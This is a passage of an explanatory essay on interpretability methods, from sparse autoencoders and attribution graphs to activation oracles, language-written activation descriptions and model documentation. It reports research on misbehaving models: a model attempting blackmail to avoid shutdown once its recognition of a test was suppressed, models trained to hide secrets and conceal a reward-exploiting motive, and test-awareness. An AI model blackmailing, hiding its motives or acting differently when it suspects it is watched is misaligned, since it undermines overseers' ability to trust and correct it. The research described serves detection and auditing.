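loss:     ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W and b terms to make the loss small. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

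Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features reproduce the activity exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, and the third does so alone with a strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Reducing that feature's strength to 4.95 would be even better, because it adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. The penalty therefore makes the reconstruction slightly wrong even when an exact one is available.

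Researchers interpret a feature by reading passages in which it is strongly active and giving it a label, such as "Texas". The loss has no term that favors features with a meaning people can name.

### A replacement model with corrections

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. To trace those connections, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and blocks of neurons process the information at each token. The transcoder learns to predict those blocks' output, again using few features at a time. Each feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the neurons with these features produces a "replacement model".

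The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Even with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement for a small 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The test excluded the easiest tokens by including only those the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors in the early layers also feed into the later ones and grow.

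Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add the difference between what the neurons produced and what the features produced. They also copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because useless features would give the same output with larger corrections.

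An attribution graph uses arrows to show which features in this corrected version influenced which others as the model produced one output token. Each arrow has a number, which is the strength of the first feature multiplied by a weight. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to "Texas". The corrections appear as error nodes, which nobody can interpret and which have arrows going out but none coming in. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

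Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence. In one example, stronger pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining features account for, fell from 0.87 to 0.58. The smaller graph is easier to read but describes less of what the model did.

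### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model correctly completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

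After the researchers had labelled the features and grouped similar ones by hand, the main part of the graph looked like this:

```
Dallas  →  Texas  ──────────┐
                            ├──→  say Austin  →  "Austin"
capital →  say a capital  ──┘
```

There were also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph suggested that the model was using both routes at once.

To check this, the researchers changed the activity of the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" while running the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

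The Sacramento result is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain it. The graph predicted what would happen when someone changed the model, as a faithful description should.

The tests confirm the outline of the graph better than its details. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features and typically used whichever layer gave the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the same change had similar effects in the corrected replacement and the original model one layer later, but increasingly different effects in later layers.

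Addition shows the same limitation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Someone with the graph could have predicted that the last digit would change, but not reliably what it would change to.

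### A quarter of the prompts, at an hour or two each

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained researcher could sometimes spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and usually understood the graph as a whole in one to two hours, but checking that understanding by intervening on the model could take longer.

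Each graph explains only one token. If a model writes an answer of 500 tokens and each graph takes an hour and a half to study, a researcher would need 750 hours to study them all, as long as one person would need to inspect the 300,000-line edition of the Riemann proof. At the same success rate, about 375 of the graphs would give no satisfying explanation. In practice, a researcher would study only some of the tokens, but choosing them requires knowing roughly what to look for.

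Some failures came from copying the attention patterns instead of explaining them. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add these explanations to the graphs.

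The standard graph shows only active features, so it can also miss explanations that depend on inactive ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer about someone whose name it recognises, it may be because these features were off. A researcher has to suspect this and add them to the graph.

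These gaps matter most when someone wants to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing wrong should make people only slightly more confident in a model.

### How 95 per cent recovered can hide a large loss

Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by putting its reconstruction into the model in place of the real activity and measuring how well the model still predicts text. The usual measure, also called loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. These figures are made up for illustration:

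| Activity in the model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 13.5 per cent |
| Reconstruction | 2.4 | 9.1 per cent |
| Removed | 10.0 | 0.0045 per cent |

Recovered loss is the share of the damage from removing the activity that the reconstruction avoids:

```
(10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 7.6 / 8.0 = 95 per cent
```

The score is high mainly because removing the activity raises the loss so much. If researchers had instead replaced the activity with its average value and got a loss of 4.0, the same reconstruction would have scored only 80 per cent.

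An increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 can also mean a large drop in capability. Suppose that halving the training computing power adds 0.1 to the loss. A model with a loss of 2.4 would then be equivalent to one trained with a sixteenth of the original computing power.

The damage may also be concentrated in a few tokens. If the model predicts 96 of every 100 tokens as well as before, and the loss on the other four rises by 10 each, the average rises by only 0.4. If those four were the answers to arithmetic problems, the model would write as fluently as before but could no longer calculate, and its recovered loss would still be 95 per cent. Newer autoencoders have improved reconstruction loss, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up post to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper on using these features as detectors, warns that this loss may be a poor guide to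 performance on the tasks people care about.

### When a simpler detector works better

Testing a tool on a practical task avoids this problem. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of the company's open model Gemma 2 9B. They compared sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activity with weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 others, including unfamiliar tricks for getting round the model's safety training and harmless requests that looked harmful.

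The linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on the new requests. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't do this even on the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had thrown away relevant information.

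The DeepMind team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results and those of other groups. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match the autoencoders at several tasks. They don't rule out other uses, and they cite earlier work in which the features helped to remove bias from classifiers. But each of those successes came from a single example, and not all were rigorously compared with simpler methods.

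The result may depend on how the model represents harmful intent as well as on the autoencoders. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a linear probe could succeed by combining many smaller concepts.

A more general defence is that a probe can only find what somebody has thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hardest step, and that their tools help because they don't require one in advance. Smith and colleagues' experience gives this some support. Using autoencoder features, they found that harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. They removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could spot this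 kind of flaw too.

For a known danger with plenty of labelled examples, the evidence clearly favours the linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum that can warn of harmful intent, but it doesn't explain what the model will do about the request. The case for feature-based tools now depends mostly on whether they help people discover things they wouldn't have thought to test, which is much harder to measure.

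### Explanations that shorten a proof

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it makes a model's performance easier to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can prove how accurate a model is by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but that proof is long and doesn't explain how the model works.

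The researchers found that the models work by paying far more attention to larger numbers and then copying the number that gets the most attention. An increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters. With this knowledge, a proof can check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³, or 262,144. The table shows the accuracy that three kinds of proof guaranteed, averaged over the 151 models:

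| What the proof uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.9 per cent |
| The model's separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3 per cent |
| More of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2 per cent |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is another 16 times shorter but loses 25 points, because the explanation doesn't fully match the model and the proof has to use worst-case assumptions for everything it leaves out.

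This test has an advantage over judging whether an explanation sounds right, because Gross and colleagues designed each procedure so that its guarantee holds whatever the model's weights are. A researcher who misunderstands the model will get a weak guarantee, but not a false one.

Worst-case errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.1. If they vary independently, they will usually mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. A lead of 5 would then be safe in practice, but a proof that doesn't include how the effects combine has to allow for all of them lowering the lead, for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

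*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations from any source. The proof's guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, and the proof's length measures its simplicity. Language models would need such explanations because their possible prompts are too numerous to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The proofs would also need a precise definition of a correct answer, which is easy to write for a task like finding the largest of four numbers but hard for giving advice or writing an essay.

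### Activity that has no words

By July 2026 researchers also had a way to read a model's activity with much less computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity would affect the model's chances of writing each token, then or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The lens uses these averages to turn a layer's activity into a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model write at some point. Once researchers have done this calculation for a model, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and they don't need to train a second network. Unlike an attribution graph, the list doesn't show how the concepts are connected.

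Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time across 50 similar questions. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

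Combinations of at most a few dozen of these word directions accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, a measure of how much the activity differs from one context to another, but this small part had a large influence. In another set of two-step questions, the researchers separated the activity for the unspoken concept into the part that word directions could reproduce and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented this swap from affecting the first part.

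The model also uses the other 90 per cent of the variance. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the word-related activity. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly.

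Much of the activity that the lens can't put into words therefore still involves concepts people have words for, such as Spanish or the length of a line. The model can supply those words if asked, but it doesn't always use the information in a form the lens can read. Someone using the lens would get a reasonable idea of how the model works out an answer in several steps, but would miss much of how it produces ordinary sentences.

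The lens can't show whether models also have concepts that people lack, as Schwartz suspects they do. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so even a familiar idea such as "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words. A concept with no name might appear as several loosely related words or not at all. Some of the lists made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether those lists reflect noise, unnamed concepts or something they failed to recognise.

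Gurnee and colleagues also removed the strongest word directions across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge hardly changed. Most predictions of ordinary text changed much less than answers to the two-step questions did. This is a real example of the problem with recovered loss, because an average over ordinary text would have hidden most of the damage. The model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, so Anthropic's claim in a plain-language summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too sweeping.

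The lens can reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive who was planning to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the emails, and the model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words that showed it recognised the scenario as artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Someone who saw only the original runs would have thought too well of the model. But Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the word-related activity, as writing Spanish does, so a list of harmless words doesn't prove that a model is safe.

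### Building the model to be readable

Developers could avoid some of this work by training a language model to use labelled concepts from the start, similar to Rudin's mammogram networks. Each label would then describe something the model has to use, so researchers wouldn't need to approximate the model with a second network. They would still need to test the labels. If the model also had an unlabelled route to its answers, it might learn to do much of its computation there, and the labelled part would explain the answers no more completely than an attribution graph with large error nodes.

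Developers' figures for such models, including Rudin's report that her networks lost no accuracy, are their own claims until someone else has tested them. The way a developer expresses a figure matters too. Suppose an ordinary model gets 30 per cent on a difficult test with four options per question, and a readable one gets 27 per cent. The developer could truthfully say that the readable model keeps 90 per cent of the ordinary model's score. But guessing would get 25 per cent, so the readable model has lost three of the five points by which the ordinary one beat guessing.

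## Descriptions of a network written by another AI

A trained researcher can spend an hour or two on a single attribution graph. A language model could do this work much faster, so several research groups have used one model to describe in plain English what happens inside another. But the describing model is also a network that nobody can read, and its descriptions can sound confident even when they are false.

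### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). In the first step, as summarised in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), an "explainer" model receives some text, with a number beside each token for how active the neuron was, and writes a short description of what activates it. In the second, a model receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token. In the third, a program scores the description by calculating the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

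Here is an invented neuron on a five-token text, with predictions from two rival descriptions:

| Token | Real activity | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "words about time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| morning | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Scoring the first description starts with subtracting each column's average from its entries. The real activity becomes −3, −3, −2, 6, 2 and the prediction becomes −2, −2, −2, 8, −2. Multiplying these token by token and adding the results gives 60. The squares add up to 62 for the real activity and 80 for the prediction. For the second description, the prediction's squares also add up to 80, but the products add up to 70.

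```
"days of the week":   60 / √(62 × 80) = 0.85
"words about time":   70 / √(62 × 80) = 0.99
```

The better description scores higher, but the worse one still scores 0.85 despite missing "morning". According to OpenAI's article of the same title, a description that scores at least 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored this high, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than people's.

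Even an explanation with a perfect score would describe only what activates a neuron, not its effect on the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might be counting sentences or preparing the model to write a capital letter.

### Why a high score can be wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues used new sentences to test 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They report that the neurons were active on only 64 per cent of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and that the descriptions covered only half of the examples that activated the neurons. Among these 300, descriptions with higher scores did not tend to be more accurate.

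The original scoring missed these errors because it used ten passages per neuron, the five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as active on "2000 and 2001". The scoring can catch this mistake only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 10,000 does, the chance of catching it is about one in 2,000. Huang and colleagues wrote test sentences from the description, so about half would contain "2001".

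They also changed neurons' activity to see whether the model's answers changed. For instance, they could give the model "The year after 2023 is" but copy in some neurons' values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, the groups of neurons they chose using GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than random groups. Neurons may have been the wrong units to describe, and researchers have since had models label sparse autoencoder features in a similar way.

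But better units would not make the wording more precise. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". A reader can't tell whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes lasagne, mozzarella or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations, but people would then have to do some of the difficult reading that plain English was supposed to spare them.

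### Putting questions to a network's activity

A newer kind of describer works from the activity itself, without a list of example passages. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the model they wanted to study and trained it to answer questions about the original's activity. To use such an oracle, a researcher runs the original model on some text and records the vectors at one layer. The researcher then writes a prompt with one placeholder token for each vector, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each recorded vector v to the activity h at its placeholder, rescaling v to the same length as h:

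```
new activity = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)
```

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A recorded vector of (0, 20) shrinks to that same length, becoming (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). The oracle then runs as any language model would and writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions the original model had received, such as what tone it should use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. The rest were requests for the tokens just before or after the recorded ones. These requests need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

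They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle had not been trained on activity from any of these versions, yet it named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that used internal activity. But on one of the three kinds of secret they tested, simply letting the model complete a sentence that began "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

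The oracle names the right word a fifth of the time. Its other answers are wrong but look the same as the right ones. Karvonen and colleagues say it often guesses incorrectly and, without training in expressing doubt, will answer even when it has little information.

### Reading the network or guessing from the text

Even a correct answer from the describer may not come from the network it is describing. Suppose the network has read "United States" and a researcher asks the describer for the country's currency. The describer may have found "dollar" in the network's activity, or it may have recognised the country there and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

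Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving a model the text and the question but no activity. On six sets of factual questions, Llama 3.1 averaged 64 per cent with the text alone, the same as a describer trained to read activity. Another model, Ministral, did better with the text alone, at 68 per cent against 61. They also found that a describer will fill in facts the original model lacks from its own knowledge.

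One way to rule this out is to ask about facts the describer can't know. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people and then gave them only a name. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so they couldn't already know, say, Maria Silva's favourite board game. The oracles answered about 14 per cent of such questions correctly for three open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies of the open models. Oracles can therefore extract something the text doesn't contain, but a right answer about a well-known fact is no evidence that they have done so.

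Better training has helped a little. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had Claude split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, their oracle's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale adjusted for chance. They say it still hallucinates often, and that in many cases a person could learn the same thing by reading the model's chain of thought.

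### From activity to words and back

An oracle's user has to know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no question. Two copies of a model are trained together. The first turns a vector of activity into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

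The study measures success by the fraction of variance explained. If the real vectors have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the rebuilt vectors have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. The study's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on another Claude model's summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. These changes made the rebuilt vectors only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in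 the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain made-up details. One in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the original text. Another, of a passage about Korean royal records, named a historical source that isn't in the passage. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. The general theme was right more often than the details, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once.

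A vague or partly wrong description can still help researchers find the cause of a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which they could read for themselves without having to trust the description.

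### How a reader could catch a false description

In the Russian case there was evidence outside the network to check, but usually there is none. A reader can compare a description's quotations with the text, but has nothing to compare with a statement such as "the model suspects a test". If the describer invents details about the text, it may invent details about the model's reasoning just as fluently. A third model could check the description, but its answer would need checking too.

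The best reply is that people can test a description without understanding the model that wrote it, by using it to predict something new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly establish whether Claude suspected it was being tested, so they set up situations in which its suspicion should rise or fall. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and usually less often after the researchers made a test more realistic. In one test of destructive coding, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never wrote that it was suspicious.

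Those two comparisons are weaker than they look because the text changed along with the model's suspicion, so a describer that only recognised the style of a test would have passed both. In a third comparison, the researchers directly strengthened or weakened the pattern of activity associated with being tested, and the descriptions changed in the expected direction. This is better evidence, although it doesn't show how strongly the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

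People can also use the description to change what the model does. Claude had to complete a couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description suggested that it was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the model then rhymed "mouse" or "house" instead.

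A second experiment rules out the explanation that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. Claude's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without naming any number, and the resulting vector made Claude give odd numbers more often than a random vector did. The description apparently captured a reason for Claude's choice. But this behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers say it doesn't seem reproducible through Claude's public interface.

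### Agents that audit a model with a planted motive

In 2023 OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses about other networks as a researcher does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an AI agent to do this and had it investigate a model with a secret motive. Other researchers at Anthropic had trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 mistaken preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

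The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know the published account of the model under investigation. The agent could ask that model for a recipe, notice that the recipe included chocolate, read descriptions of the model's activity behind the answer and plan its next question. It succeeded if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models.

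According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with the natural-language autoencoder, and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools. The descriptions therefore helped, but about six out of seven audits still failed. Running more audits would make a correct report more likely, but an auditor without the answer key would have to pick it out from the wrong ones. If each audit had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, ten audits would have a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report, along with about nine wrong ones.

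The test was also easier than a real audit. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found activity related to the motive. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual preferences but not the motive behind them. Another Claude model graded the reports, and the researchers had changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the network. That change is reasonable because such evidence can be correct, but it favours agents with tools that supply it. When agents could search the early training documents, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

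A blind audit is still the most demanding of these checks. A describer can pass a prediction test by guessing from the text, and an intervention tests only the claim that somebody chose to edit. In an audit, the agent has to find the important fact among many irrelevant ones, and the researchers know the right answer because they planted it. But researchers can plant only motives they have thought of, so an agent's success in finding these is limited evidence that it would find motives that arise by accident.

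*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes relying less on models trained to describe a network's activity in words. A system would translate a question from a doctor, for example, into explicit hypotheses about the network and test each one before answering. The doctor could then see which tests a claim had passed. The paper is a research agenda, so there are no results yet to compare with the 12 to 15 per cent.

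### A model that teaches its user

All these tools write the same kind of description for everyone, though a specialist and a beginner need different explanations. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model explain itself through conversation, as a good teacher would. The model would keep track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and use this to decide what to explain next. The user would gradually learn to predict what the model will do.

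Kim and colleagues imagine extending the AlphaZero experiment, in which grandmasters studied a fixed set of puzzles, by adding a conversational tutor. The tutor might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and design the next puzzle accordingly. The player could also ask questions. To measure success, researchers could test whether the player can predict the machine's judgement of new positions. Kim and colleagues haven't built such a tutor.

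The paper acknowledges that conversation with a model is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation, meaning one that would let people prove or test every valid statement about the model. Conversation covers only what the user and the model happen to discuss, so it may miss important behaviour, particularly if the model is trying to mislead. For high-stakes safety work, the paper recommends methods that examine the network directly. Even an honest model may not know why it behaves as it does, just as native speakers can use a language fluently without being able to explain its grammar.

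Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers question a model that may be deceptive while altering its internal activity, and compare its explanations with the effects. A contradiction would show that an explanation was wrong, but not that the model was lying, since a model that misunderstands itself would also contradict the evidence.

A tutor that knows its user well could also make a wrong explanation more convincing. Kaufman and Murali found that incomplete explanations made programmers more confident without making them more accurate, and those explanations weren't adapted to the reader. The test on new examples is therefore essential, and someone other than the tutor should choose them.

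### Stored descriptions and descriptions on request

People already store descriptions of networks. On 9 November 2026, the public library Neuronpedia announced that it covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models and had 1.3 million explanations from its community. Such a library may seem unnecessary if an AI can write a description whenever someone needs one.

The first difficulty is that a describer may not give the same answer twice, because describers usually choose their words partly at random. If an oracle answers a question one way 60 per cent of the time and another way 40 per cent, two people who each ask once will get different answers 48 per cent of the time. The wording of the question also matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes to a question raised or lowered scores by as much as 10 per cent.

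Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps identify its more reliable answers. In one of Bauer and colleagues' tests, an oracle named a secret word correctly 46.6 per cent of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent of the kept answers were right. But they kept an answer in only 19.4 per cent of cases, so 1,000 cases would produce about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and 806 with no answer. Turning off the randomness would take less computation, but the oracle would just give the same wrong answers each time.

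Comparing models over time is harder. Suppose descriptions mention testing in 26 per cent of one model's answers and in 10 per cent of its successor's. The new model may be less suspicious, or its new describer may mention suspicion less often. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer could use the old describer on both models with the same prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their describers seem to work on closely related versions of a model, though they haven't studied this carefully. A describer probably wouldn't work on an unrelated model. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activity, it got none of the currencies right, whereas a copy of Llama got 79 per cent right.

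Readers also need a common text to agree on what they have learned. A stored description can be vague, like the one about pizza, but everyone can argue about the same words. In a conversation, each person who asks what "related" means may get a different answer. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the model write a report at the end of the conversation. A colleague could then use the report to predict the model's behaviour on new examples, which would test whether the report makes sense to someone who wasn't there.

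A researcher who wants an idea to investigate and will test it by other means can therefore use a description generated on request instead of a stored one, as in the Russian case. A developer who compares versions, or an investigator who has to establish what people knew before an accident, needs a stored record of the answer somebody received, along with the question, the input text and the exact versions of both models.

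It would also make sense to keep the recorded activity, because a better describer might reveal something in it that today's tools don't detect. With 4,096 16-bit numbers for each token, one layer's activity over a 10,000-token conversation takes about 82 megabytes. Describing every token of the same conversation with a natural-language autoencoder would require generating about five million tokens of text. The activity takes little space to store, but a future describer would have to be trained to interpret it, so the developer would also need to keep the old model.

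## Documentation written for users and regulators

A hospital that buys an AI system, or a regulator that inspects one, needs to know who made it, what it is for, how well it did in tests and where it fails. A developer can write all of that down without being able to read the network, much as a drug company can report clinical trial results without knowing exactly how the drug works. The hospital or regulator rarely needs to know what a particular feature inside the network represents.

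### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard document of this kind, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers, buyers and policymakers to be able to compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that the cards were meant to be only a page or two long. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes their nine sections, which cover matters such as the model's version, training data and test results, who is responsible for it, and how to contact them.

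Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people. One of their two sample cards was for a program that detects smiles. Suppose such a program is right about 95 per cent of 1,000 photographs. It could be right about 873 of the 900 that show younger adults (97 per cent) but only 77 of the 100 that show older people. A buyer who runs a care home can learn this from the card and choose another program without knowing how either one recognises a smile.

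Developers of large language models now publish much longer documents, called system cards. In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It could report this because it had measured what both models wrote. No card could describe what Astra computes when it writes nothing down, or how it will behave in situations unlike any OpenAI tested.

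### What European law requires

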